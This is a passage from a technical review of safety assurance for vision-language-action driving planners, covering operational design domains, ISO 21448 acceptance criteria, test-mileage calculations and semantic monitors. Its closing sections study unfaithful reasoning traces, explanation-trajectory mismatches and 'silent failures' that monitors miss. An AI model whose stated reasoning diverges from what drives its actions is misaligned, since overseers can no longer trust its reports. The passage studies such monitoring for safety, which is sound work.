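Stop-signal scenes tolerate more noise than lane keeping, yet 11.8 per cent of their failures fall in the two worst bands, against 2.9 per cent for lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the kind of decision involved. A traffic light has high contrast and stays visible through a lot of noise, but a model that misreads it goes instead of stopping. In lane keeping, errors start at lower noise levels, but they are small corrections of the path.

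The 11.8 and 2.9 per cent are shares of the pairs whose explanation changed. The last column converts them to shares of all pairs, using eight pairs per clip. For stop signals, 11.8 per cent of 602 is about 71 pairs out of 2,416, or 2.9 per cent of all pairs. After the conversion, the rate for stop signals is still nearly four times the rate for lane keeping.

### The two-part entry and its limits

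Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose that the ODD should contain two numbers for each kind of scene s: the noise limit σ\*(s) and the share of failures in the two worst bands. A scene passes if

σ ≤ σ\*(s) and P(two worst bands | explanation changed, s) ≤ π\*,

where π\* is the highest share that the developer will accept. They map the parts to clauses of ISO 21448. The noise limit belongs to the specification of the function and its ODD (clause 5.2), and the point at which it is exceeded counts as a triggering condition (7.3). The share of severe failures supplies the severity (6.4), both numbers together form the acceptance criterion (6.5), and the completed argument supports the decision to release (12). They do not derive π\* from an acceptable level of risk.

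If a developer set π\* at 5 per cent, lane keeping would pass up to σ = 50, but stop signals would fail at every noise level, even in a clear image. The share pools all eight disturbances, so a stricter noise limit cannot lower it. To make the entry usable, the developer would have to calculate the share separately for each disturbance and strength, which would leave few severe failures in each group.

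Different scenes plausibly need different limits, but several of the individual limits are uncertain. When the clips were repeatedly resampled, stop signals kept their limit of 70 in only 56.2 per cent of resamples and intersections kept theirs in 58.0 per cent. The overall limit is fragile too. On the 1,558 clips with a scene label, the mean error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres and the permitted maximum was 2.209, so the choice between 50 and 70 depended on a difference of half a centimetre. The six bands may also be less distinct than they appear, because a smooth distribution with a long tail can need several bell curves to fit it. The paper presents the bands as a summary of this data set, not as a general property of driving VLAs.

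Distance from the recorded path is also a weak measure of harm. A car that stops needlessly at a green light on an empty road may end up far from that path and hurt nobody, whereas a drift of one metre can put it in front of an oncoming truck. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they had no data on collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules. They call their analysis exploratory. They tested one model on one data set, and their disturbances altered only pixels, so they did not cover problems such as delayed or missing frames. They also remark that no automotive safety standard yet covers VLA planners. Since ISO 21448 does cover planning algorithms, they presumably mean that no standard has provisions specific to VLA planners.

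A vehicle could use limits of this kind only if it could identify the kind of scene it was in. The study took this information from labels in the data set. On the road, some component has to detect a stop signal before the vehicle can apply the limit for stop signals, and a planner that has missed the signal cannot be that component.

### The police officer is inside the ODD

All eight disturbances change a scene's appearance but not its meaning. In the example of the police officer at the red light, the image is clear, but the planner misidentifies whom the officer is beckoning. An ordinary ODD for a car driven in town does not exclude that situation.

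| Attribute | What the ODD permits | At the red light |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Urban streets, junctions with traffic lights | Junction with traffic lights |
| Weather | Rain below 2.5 mm per hour | Dry |
| Light | Daylight | Midday |
| Speed | Up to 50 km/h | Stationary |
| Other road users | Vehicles, cyclists, people on foot | Crossing cars, one person on foot |

Under ISO 34503, anyone who uses a road is a "traffic agent", including the officer. A monitor that checked these five attributes would correctly report that the car was within its ODD while the car pulled out into the crossing traffic.

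Real vehicles have made comparable mistakes. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) cites an automated vehicle that passed a school bus showing its stop signal, and a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software might drive them onto a flooded road. An ODD could cover the flooded road with a limit on water depth. The school bus is more like the officer, because the object is familiar and the difficulty is in what it requires of other drivers.

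### Adding meanings to the list

A developer could follow precedent and add attributes that describe meaning. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists social norms and customary signals between road users among the things an ODD should describe. It also says an ODD should state which elements are rare but in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. A companion list of events that a vehicle must detect and respond to includes civilians directing traffic and police commands to pull over, so Koopman and Fratrik expect the vehicle to handle such commands, not merely avoid them.

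ISO 34503 lets developers add attributes, but these must also have an objective measurement. "No police officer within 50 metres of the junction" arguably qualifies, since testers can check whether a detector finds officers at that distance. "No gesture addressed to another driver" doesn't, unless developers define it using scenes that people have labelled. Even then, to check whether it is within the ODD, the vehicle would have to make the same judgement that the planner makes when driving.

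The attribute that a vehicle can check therefore covers more situations than the planner gets wrong. If the ODD excludes all officers near junctions, it also excludes the many cases where the planner would have understood the gesture. The list of exclusions would also be as open-ended as the contexts in an STPA, because it would need entries for school buses, workers with flags, funeral processions and so on.

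### Restricting the planner to very small domains

Developers can restrict the conditions in which the planner operates instead of trying to describe more of the world. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) proposed dividing an ODD into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs. They were working out the safe distance to the car in front. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), they calculated that a car on ice needs a gap of 727 metres behind a car with excellent brakes. The gap falls to about 40 metres if the following car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the car in front brakes at no more than 1 g. A single rule for all conditions would have to use the longer distance, which is too long to be acceptable on a dry summer day. With micro-ODDs, the car only has to allow for the worst case within its current conditions.

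Koopman and colleagues aim to prove safety inside each small domain and confine the uncertainty to the choice of domain. In simplified form:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(wrong domain chosen) + P(unsafe | right domain)

A valid proof makes the last term zero if its assumptions hold. The remaining risk is that the vehicle chooses the wrong domain, for example by applying the rules for dry asphalt on ice. Separate domains are therefore useful only where the vehicle can observe the difference between them or estimate it with little uncertainty. When choosing a domain, the vehicle can also consider what is likely to happen next. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, the vehicle should switch to a domain with very low speeds because a child may follow.

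The same idea could apply to the junction. A domain called "junction under police control" might require the car to stay behind the line until a remote operator confirms the officer's signal. Inside that domain, the car could not repeat the mistake by itself. It would still have to recognise that an officer has taken control of the junction, but that is easier than working out whom the officer is waving at.

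Geographical limits work less well. Restricting a route to ten known junctions gives developers fewer layouts to study, but an officer may turn up at any of them, or on a motorway after a crash. Under ISO 34503, everything inside a zone named in the ODD belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. Small domains are more convincing where the operator controls the people as well as the place. In a container port, the operator can allow only certain staff to direct vehicles and require them to use a fixed set of signals, so an engineer can write down what each signal means. But a port run this way has much less need for a planner with general knowledge.

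### Detecting that the vehicle has left its domain

Excluding situations and dividing the ODD both depend on noticing when the vehicle crosses a boundary. If there is a human driver, the driver does this. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits, and that recognising that it has left its ODD is harder than stopping safely afterwards. In their example, a vehicle trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

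The planner is a poor choice for this task. If it wrongly interprets the officer as waving its own car through, it will also classify the situation as ordinary, with a clear instruction, so the error that causes the dangerous manoeuvre also suppresses the warning. Conventional anomaly detectors would not help much either. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), they look for signs of perception errors or measure the perception system's uncertainty, but at the red light perception is correct and its measured uncertainty may be zero.

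A separate language model might detect what these detectors miss. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a vision-language model that runs alongside the driving software and triggers a fail-safe handover when it detects that a scene violates a constraint. Adejumo and colleagues tested a related monitor that works in two stages. It first uses a short video clip that ends before the outcome to infer whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 85 of 110 wrong responses and raised 15 false alarms on 125 correct ones.

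In a variant of the test, it caught only 19 of 40 cases in which the car failed to react to a real hazard that looked unusual, the kind of error that matters most here. It caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a stop sign on a billboard. It also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, so it can be used to review recordings but is not yet fast enough to serve as a safeguard on the road.

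Faster hardware would not solve the problem of false alarms. If one situation in 1,000 calls for an alarm, then in 100,000 situations a monitor with these error rates would catch 77 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 12,000 false alarms. The real number of false alarms might be lower, since even the correct clips in the test showed deliberately confusing scenes. But a false alarm can cause an unnecessary stop, which is itself a hazard in dense traffic, as Ünal and colleagues note. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, and Koopman and Widen observe that such incidents often involve a vehicle that has immobilised itself to avoid a crash.

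In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a vision-language monitor did better when its prompt listed known failure modes of the system. A developer who knows about the officer can therefore improve the monitor, but could also have added the officer to the ODD. For failures nobody has discovered, the monitor depends on its general knowledge, and if it was trained on much the same text and images as the planner, it may misread the same gestures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see no feasible way to confirm that two such systems fail independently.

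They insist that a detector that determines the current ODD must itself be assured. They consider this possible for micro-ODDs because distinguishing, for example, heavy traffic from an open highway is a simple task that perhaps doesn't need AI. Recognising an officer is harder, but the detector should still need less judgement than the decision it protects. It is easier to establish that "a person is standing in the junction and moving their arms" than that "this person is signalling to our car". If the vehicle treats the presence of such a person as an exit from its ODD, it will sometimes stop for somebody hailing a taxi, but it will no longer depend on the planner to understand the gesture.

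### Rare situations

A strict ODD conflicts with the reason for installing a language-model planner, because an ODD has to be testable and developers want the planner for the cases that are hardest to test. The paper that introduced Alpamayo R1 has "the long tail" in its title, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each very rare. Hu and colleagues count generalisation among the advantages of VLAs, but list robustness in these situations among the unsolved problems.

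An ODD can include rare situations, as Koopman and Fratrik's examples of toll booths and police stops show. Developers can stage an officer at a junction hundreds of times with different gestures and positions, and include police control in the ODD if the planner performs well enough. They can't stage a situation that nobody has imagined, although the planner's general knowledge should help most in such situations.

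One option is for the developer to claim safety only for the listed conditions and treat any wider ability of the planner as a reserve for when events force the vehicle out of its ODD. Koopman and colleagues provide for such cases with "defensive" domains outside the ODD, in which the vehicle stays as safe as it can, usually by stopping. A planner that can recognize that it has stopped in front of a fire station could be very useful there. But if the safety case relies on the planner to choose a better place to stop, it does so in the conditions for which the developer has the least evidence.

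The developer therefore has to decide in advance whether the ODD includes police officers. Including them requires tests of how the planner interprets their signals, and excluding them requires a way to detect them that doesn't share the planner's mistakes. If the ODD names a city zone and doesn't mention officers, ISO's rule for zones includes them anyway, and the developer has claimed an ability that may be untested.

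## Acceptance criteria and the amount of testing needed

Even inside its ODD, a planner will sometimes misjudge a situation. The developer therefore has to set a limit on how often this may happen (the acceptance criterion in ISO 21448) and decide how to show that the planner stays within it (the validation target).

### From the criterion to the target

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, show how an acceptance criterion determines the amount of testing, using ISO's example of an automatic emergency braking system that may brake for no reason. The example uses rear-end collisions caused by human drivers as its benchmark. Dividing the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of these collisions gives the average distance between them, and the system may not brake needlessly more often than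 that. A safety factor can make the limit stricter. The developer then chooses a test method, here driving on public roads, and a statistical model that converts the limit into the distance the test cars must cover. Each further hazardous behaviour needs its own calculation.

ISO allows both quantitative and qualitative acceptance criteria, as Putze and colleagues point out, but a developer who limits the rate of harm has to estimate that rate. For a planner, even the human benchmark is hard to establish, because accident statistics count rear-end collisions but rarely record how often drivers misread a police officer's gesture.

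### Four principles for setting the criterion

ISO 21448 lists four principles that can justify a criterion. Betschinske and colleagues describe the data that each one needs.

| Principle | The remaining risk is acceptable if | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*) | The new system is, overall, no more dangerous than a comparable established one | Criteria that the established system had to meet |
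| Positive risk balance (PRB) | The system prevents more harm than it causes, usually in comparison with human drivers | Accident statistics and estimates of the risk reduction |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction would take an unreasonable effort | Feasibility of further safety measures |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

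BMW used a positive risk balance for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams. Werling and colleagues write the condition as

k · λ_system < λ_human,

where λ is the number of injuries per hour and k is a safety factor above 1. The condition must hold separately for three levels: light injuries or worse, severe injuries or worse, and deaths. They count only crashes that the system causes itself, and exclude those that result from other people's misconduct and that the system could not have prevented.

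Under ALARP, a developer must instead show that reducing the risk further was not reasonably practicable. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) discusses remotely driven cars that brake sharply when they lose their connection. The safety case for such a car would have to explain why no gentler fallback was reasonably practicable, however rare the resulting crashes. Similarly, a developer whose planner misreads officers' signals would have to explain why the car could not wait for a remote operator to confirm them.

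### How much failure-free driving is enough

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT). The reasoning is then the same as for repeated test runs, with hours in place of runs. For a confidence α, it gives the formula in ISO 21448's annex:

T = −ln(1 − α) / λ

In September 2026 Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's research institute for automotive standards, named a maximum of one incident per 10,000 operating hours as one of the most important figures for automated driving. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) quotes him in connection with a planned international standard. At 95 per cent confidence:

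T = −ln(0.05) × 10,000 hours = 2.996 × 10,000 hours ≈ 30,000 hours

A hundred test cars running eight hours a day could finish in 38 days.

Deaths are much rarer than incidents. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the US road safety regulator, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. The same formula gives:

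T = 2.996 × 100 million miles / 1.02 ≈ 294 million miles

A fleet of 4,000 cars, each covering 150 miles a day, would need about 16 months. One death during that time would raise the requirement to 465 million miles. Strictly, the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because deaths in the same car are not independent events. Since there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths, the true requirement is somewhat higher.

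The choice of principle greatly changes the result. To illustrate MEM, Werling and colleagues allow one twentieth of a natural death rate of 2 in 10,000 per year, spread over 400 hours of driving. A separate example uses invented statistics in which human drivers in traffic jams cause 10 deaths in a billion hours.

| Criterion | Tolerated rate | Failure-free exposure at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
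| Li's incident limit | 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
| US road deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 294 million miles, or about 10 million hours at 30 mph |
| MEM | 2.5 per 100 million hours | 120 million hours |
| Human drivers in the invented traffic jams | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million hours |

MEM is about twelve times stricter than the average fatality rate on US roads but laxer than the rate for human driving in the traffic jams, where few people die. The comparison is rough because MEM limits the risk to an individual, while the other rates count everyone killed. Li's limit can't replace a fatality criterion, because at 30 mph it keeps deaths within the US rate only if at most about one incident in 330 is fatal.

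A test that allows no failures can also reject a good system. A vehicle as safe as the average US driver has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 294 million miles without a death. A vehicle with half the human death rate has a 22 per cent chance, and one with a tenth of the rate has a 74 per cent chance. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle is more dangerous than a human driver.

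### Dividing the risk among components

Li said that developers would have to divide his limit among AI subsystems and scenarios. The simplest way is to divide it equally. If the vehicle fails whenever any one of ten subsystems fails, each subsystem may fail once in 100,000 hours and needs 300,000 failure-free hours of testing. Dividing the limit makes testing harder unless the developer can use knowledge about how failures lead to harm.

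ISO's annex does this by splitting the tolerated rate of harm A into factors:

A = R × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour HB. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, that nobody then controls the situation, and that the harm is severe. Suppose the developer tolerates one serious injury per ten million hours from cars wrongly entering junctions. If a crossing vehicle is close in 10 per cent of cases, nobody avoids the crash in half of those, and a fifth of the crashes cause serious injury, the three probabilities multiply to 0.01. The acceptable rate of wrong entries is then one per 100,000 hours, and the testing needed falls from 30 million hours to 300,000.

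Putze and colleagues object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm, and that it treats the probabilities as known facts about traffic, although they depend on the system. A car that prefers motorways, for example, meets more trucks. This dependence matters in the example of the police officer at the red light, where the planner pulls out because it has misread a signal to the crossing traffic. A crossing vehicle is then almost certainly close, so the probability of one being there is near 1 instead of 0.1, and the tolerable rate falls to one in a million hours. The crossing driver is probably also less ready to brake, because the officer has just told them to go.

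Their replacement adds up every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(harm|E,B,T)

Each factor now depends on what came before it, and each needs its own evidence. The bound holds only if harm never arises from a combination missing from the list, which is a very strong assumption for a planner that responds to meanings.

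BMW divided its risk by scenario before assigning requirements to components. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane about once every 50 hours, and one in ten collisions with it would be fatal. If the scenario may cause at most one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most one in two million encounters. Testing this directly would take about two million successful trials, so they use the three-sensor vote instead.

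The vote protects only against errors made before the planner, so a single planner must meet the whole budget by itself in scenes like the one at the red light. A second planner would help only to the extent that the two fail independently. Werling and colleagues warn against assuming independence even for sensors, since radar and lidar may both struggle to tell a stationary object from its background.

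### Scenes, fleets and updates

The exposure formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a planner's rate depends on the scene. It may be close to zero on an empty motorway and high at a junction where police are directing traffic. Thirty thousand hours on motorways would therefore provide almost no evidence of how the planner responds to police officers. Test hours count only if they include difficult scenes in the same proportion as later use.

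The formula also holds only if failures are independent, which they may not be in a fleet running one model. Human drivers misread an officer for their own separate reasons, but a thousand cars with the same weights can all make the same mistake on the same day. Koopman and Widen describe a line of robotaxis stranded in San Francisco after a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile network. A power cut that puts officers at fifty junctions could similarly cause many planners to fail at once. If failures come in groups of ten on average, the groups are ten times rarer than the failures, so a failure-free test has to last ten times as long. For Li's limit, that means 300,000 hours instead of 30,000.

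Koopman observes in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change or extension of the service area can make earlier miles less predictive. If the fleet of 4,000 cars received a new model every month, each version would cover about 18 million miles, 6 per cent of the miles needed to meet the fatality criterion. The combined record of all versions is useful evidence about the developer, but it cannot rule out a new error in the latest version.

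BMW reduces the driving needed to test perception software by recording sensor data and the true positions of objects during track tests, then feeding the recordings to each new version. This works less well for a planner because the recorded traffic does not react to it. If the new version edges forward where the old one waited, the recording no longer shows what would have happened, and the developer needs a simulator or another drive.

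Monitoring after release covers part of the gap. At BMW, a team working around the clock reviews every emergency stop manoeuvre in the customer fleet and can have the function switched off on particular stretches of road. But a planner that confidently misreads a gesture may not trigger an emergency stop, so the developer would also have to look for near misses and traffic violations.

### Testing by scenario and in simulation

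Scenario-based testing avoids the wait for rare events. Testers run each scenario many times and weight the result by how often it occurs on the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates the risk in this way over the whole ODD:

risk = Σ exposure(s) × P(crash|s) × consequences(s)

An officer who appears once in 1,000 hours can thus appear 1,000 times in a week of tests. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes these scenario-based criteria from global ones, which developers can check only with data from real operation. It adds that developers still need enough confidence that unknown scenarios will not cause the system to violate the criteria.

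The weights are harder to obtain for misjudgements than for physical events. Software can search a fleet's recordings for vehicles that cut in at less than ten metres. Counting scenes in which an officer signals to somebody else requires software that can interpret the signal, or people to watch the recordings. If such scenes are three times as common as the developer assumed, they contribute three times as much risk as estimated, and more test runs will not reveal the mistake.

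Most of these runs take place in simulation, and in November 2026 ISO published a specification for judging whether a simulator can be trusted. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, ISO/PAS 34506 is used to assess the simulator's performance, how it was developed, and how testers use it. The specification can support the evidence for approval under the new UN Regulation No. 185, which requires a combination of virtual, track and road tests. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the specification, hoped it would expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

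Tests with simulated people can reveal misjudgements that a tester has anticipated and scripted. A tester can place an officer at a virtual junction, turn the body by ten degrees at a time, change the uniform or the traffic, and find the point at which the planner starts to treat the signal as addressed to it. On a real road this would be slow and dangerous. But whoever writes the script also sets the correct answer, by deciding whom the officer is addressing. Pedestrians that move at random, as in the simulator tests of SimLingo, will hardly ever produce a meaningful gesture, so more hours of testing with them add little.

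A simulator can reproduce braking distances to the centimetre and still animate an officer whose gaze, shoulders and timing don't match a real officer's. The planner may then fail in the simulator and succeed on the road, or the reverse. Developers could check this by having real officers perform a sample of the scripted scenes on a test track and comparing the planner's decisions in the simulated and track versions of each scene. Agreement would support using the simulator for those gestures, but not for those of a crossing guard or a construction worker. The simulated drivers must also obey the officer, or the tester will misjudge how dangerous the planner's mistake was.

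Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing road testing, using emergency braking as their example. They found that every method had substantial gaps and that none could replace road tests entirely. That conclusion probably applies even more strongly to language-model planners, because road tests are the main way to expose them to gestures that nobody scripted.

### Is average risk the right measure?

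All these calculations use an average as the target. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that an average can improve while safety, as most people understand it, gets worse. He imagines that automated cars replace all others and US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses the example to argue that safety requires more than a positive risk balance, since hardly anyone would accept the result.

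Koopman calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots". They may involve a vulnerable group, a type of traffic offence or a weakness of the system. A planner seems prone to them because a misjudgement that comes from the model's weights recurs in similar scenes. If a planner misreads people who direct traffic, much of the risk falls on police officers and road workers, while the fleet's average risk may hardly change.

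Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, and extending the definition of risk to include patterns of losses and their importance to the people affected. Their *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* (2024) keeps a positive risk balance as one of several criteria, which also include avoiding negligent driving and limiting the transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. A good result on one criterion cannot make up for a failure on another.

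Koopman's constraints require driving comparable to that of a competent human, and he explicitly opposes holding back a system that has passed the risk-balance threshold in order to improve its risk balance further. The industry's usual answer, as he reports it, is that critics demand perfection while people die, and some proponents see a moral duty to deploy. The harm from delay is real, since NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths on US roads in the first half of 2026 alone, but this answer doesn't address the standard Koopman proposes.

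A better defence of the average is practical. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* argues that road authorities need unambiguous results they can explain to politicians and the public, and that risk is a widely understood concept. A list of constraints is harder to apply because somebody has to choose which groups to protect, and if twenty groups are each tested at the 5 per cent level, one on average will look worse off by chance. A strict ban on raising the risk to any group could also block a system that halves deaths in every other group.

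Werling and colleagues don't respond to Koopman, but their version of the risk balance meets part of his objection by treating deaths separately from lighter injuries and giving each dangerous scenario a budget. However, they let developers move budget between scenarios as the system's performance becomes clearer, as long as the total doesn't increase. That rule wouldn't prevent the remaining risk from ending up at school crossings.

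Putze and colleagues report that ISO 21448 goes beyond average risk by also requiring that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The imagined school crossings would violate that condition once the pattern was known. Koopman is right that a positive risk balance is insufficient, but for known scenarios the standard already requires more than that. The practical dispute is about who sets the additional limits and how strict they are.

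Such limits have the advantage that developers can test a planner against them. A developer could require that the planner mistake a signal meant for other drivers for its own in fewer than one in 1,000 varied, staged scenes. Showing this takes about 3,000 scenes without an error, a test the developer can repeat for every new version of the model. Testing against the fatality criterion takes 294 million miles, and the developer will usually update the model before finishing.

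## Whether a planner's stated reasoning can serve as safety evidence

A perception network that misses a pedestrian leaves no explanation, but many language-model planners write a reasoning trace with each action. In the example of the police officer at the red light, the trace might read "proceed because the officer is waving us through". An engineer who compared this trace with the recording would see that the planner had misunderstood whom the officer was waving at.

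A planner's reasoning trace may offer a way to certify it without first writing down good judgement as rules. The trace contains a decision and a reason for it. A person or a program can check the reason against the scene, and then the action against the decision. The trace would serve as a specification that the planner generates anew for each scene. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue in *Lost in Fog* that engineers certifying software under ISO 21448 can question and audit such a model in ways they cannot with a black box.

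A planner's stated reasoning can serve as safety evidence only if the reasoning is correct, the trajectory matches it, and it influenced the choice of trajectory. Most of the evidence concerns NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose training data are unusually well suited to this purpose. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), each training explanation pairs one explicit driving decision with only the factors that motivate it.

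### Is the stated reason correct?

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) of the University of Virginia present DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 pairs of explanation and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5. The model drove in a simulator whose scenes NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. The researchers judged each explanation without looking at the trajectory, and counted it as reliable if the images supported its claims, the manoeuvre it described was safe, and the reason it gave justified that manoeuvre.

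Fifty of the 150 explanations (33.3 per cent) were unreliable. Forty-three relied on something the images did not support. For example, one included an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, when that vehicle was in the next lane. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent. Some had two of these faults.

| Decision in the explanation | Reliable explanations | Share |
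|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yield | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The explanations were most reliable for routine driving, where engineers need them least. Yielding is the category closest to the junction with the officer, but its eight cases are too few for a firm estimate.

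The labels are somewhat uncertain. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second independently labelled only ten. They agreed on reliability in nine of those, a result compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 56 per cent. In a later set of 19 hazardous cases, they agreed on 13. Yu and colleagues also chose scenes for variety, so the one-third figure does not estimate how often the model gives bad reasons in ordinary traffic.

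Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, report worse results for the older Alpamayo R1. They ran it on 100 clips, three times each, and in 88 clips the explanation changed with the random seed, though some of the changes may have been only in wording. They also counted 94 cases in which the explanation did not mention a pedestrian. That number probably overstates the problem, because they looked for any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. NVIDIA trains the model to mention only what motivates its decision, so the explanation should not include, for example, a person walking along the pavement behind the car.

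A vehicle that used traces as specifications would have to reject unreliable ones while driving. Yu and colleagues relied on people to screen the traces and name automatic screening as future work. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a possible approach, TRUST, in which a small added component predicts, before the model generates an action, whether the reasoning will be correct, based on the images and the unfinished trace. However, using such a predictor would require evidence that it works for police gestures.

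### Does the trajectory match the reason?

Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the accompanying trajectory, which might, for example, only slow the vehicle when the explanation described a stop. Yu and colleagues built three kinds of monitor to detect these mismatches automatically. The simplest matches phrases in the explanation to measured movements. The second gives the explanation and the planned waypoints to a language model, which scores how well they agree. The third also gives that model the position of each waypoint relative to the lane.

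Without the lane data, an explanation that matches the car's movement can seem to contradict it when the road bends. In one case the explanation was to nudge left around a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matched the explanation.

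The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, waypoints only | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane data | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane data | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

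Jev 1.14 is fast because it returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. It took about 0.1 seconds per pair, which matches the interval between Alpamayo's plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 0.78 with lane data, took 3.75 seconds. Opus 5.5 has no published time in this test. At ten plans a second, Jev's error rate would mean about three false alarms every second, and even Opus's would mean one every two seconds. A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row, but it then misses more mismatches. With a small Qwen model as the judge, waiting raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent and lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

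A mismatch is some evidence that a trajectory is unsafe. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27 per cent), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3 per cent). A gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand such samples, although it rests on nine unsafe trajectories. The monitor with Opus and lane data caught seven of the nine and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. Two simple safety monitors that ignore the explanation caught at most four of the unsafe ones.

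These results cover only the explanations that people had already found reliable. The other 50 pairs contained eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the collection. A vehicle with perfect versions of both checks could accept a plan only if its explanation was reliable and its trajectory matched. On the 150 pairs, it would reject 15 of the 17 unsafe plans, but also 61 of the 133 safe ones. A car that discarded nearly half of its safe plans could not drive normally, so even perfect checks of this kind would not be enough on their own to determine whether the car may proceed.

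### A changed explanation as a warning

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested a simpler signal, whether an explanation changes when the image is disturbed, which doesn't require judging whether the explanation is true. They used the clips and image disturbances from which they later derived severity bands for the ODD. When a disturbance changed Alpamayo R1's explanation, the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres it moved when the explanation stayed the same.

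They then used a changed explanation as an alarm for deviations above 5 metres. Each deviation combines 64 points, so 5 metres spread evenly over them corresponds to only about 0.6 metres at each. The alarm detected 65 per cent of these events, and 83 per cent of alarms were correct. It worked best under mild disturbance. With the strongest noise, the false-alarm rate rose from 4 to 27 per cent, and the model still produced phrases as confident as before, such as "the lane ahead is clear".

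Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that a vehicle on the road has no undisturbed image to compare with, so they suggest comparing explanations from successive frames. But they had fixed the random seed, which removed the variation that Mayumu and colleagues found in 88 of 100 clips. With random sampling on, many explanations would change for reasons unrelated to the scene, and each change could trigger a false alarm.

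The opposite error, in which the trajectory changes but the explanation stays the same, is more dangerous. It occurred in 38 of 265 runs (14.3 per cent) when Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera's images. They call these cases silent failures because a monitor that reads only the explanation cannot detect them.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between explanation and trajectory as a correlation. Noise in the image could disturb both without either affecting the other. In that case, a changed explanation can still be a useful warning, but it would not show that the planner's stated reasoning determines its trajectory.

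### Faithfulness

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance whether or not it is faithful. Alpamayo R1's traces appear to be functional. In *Lost in Fog*, the model's average error was 11.8 per cent lower when it wrote an explanation than when the researchers cut the text off after one token.

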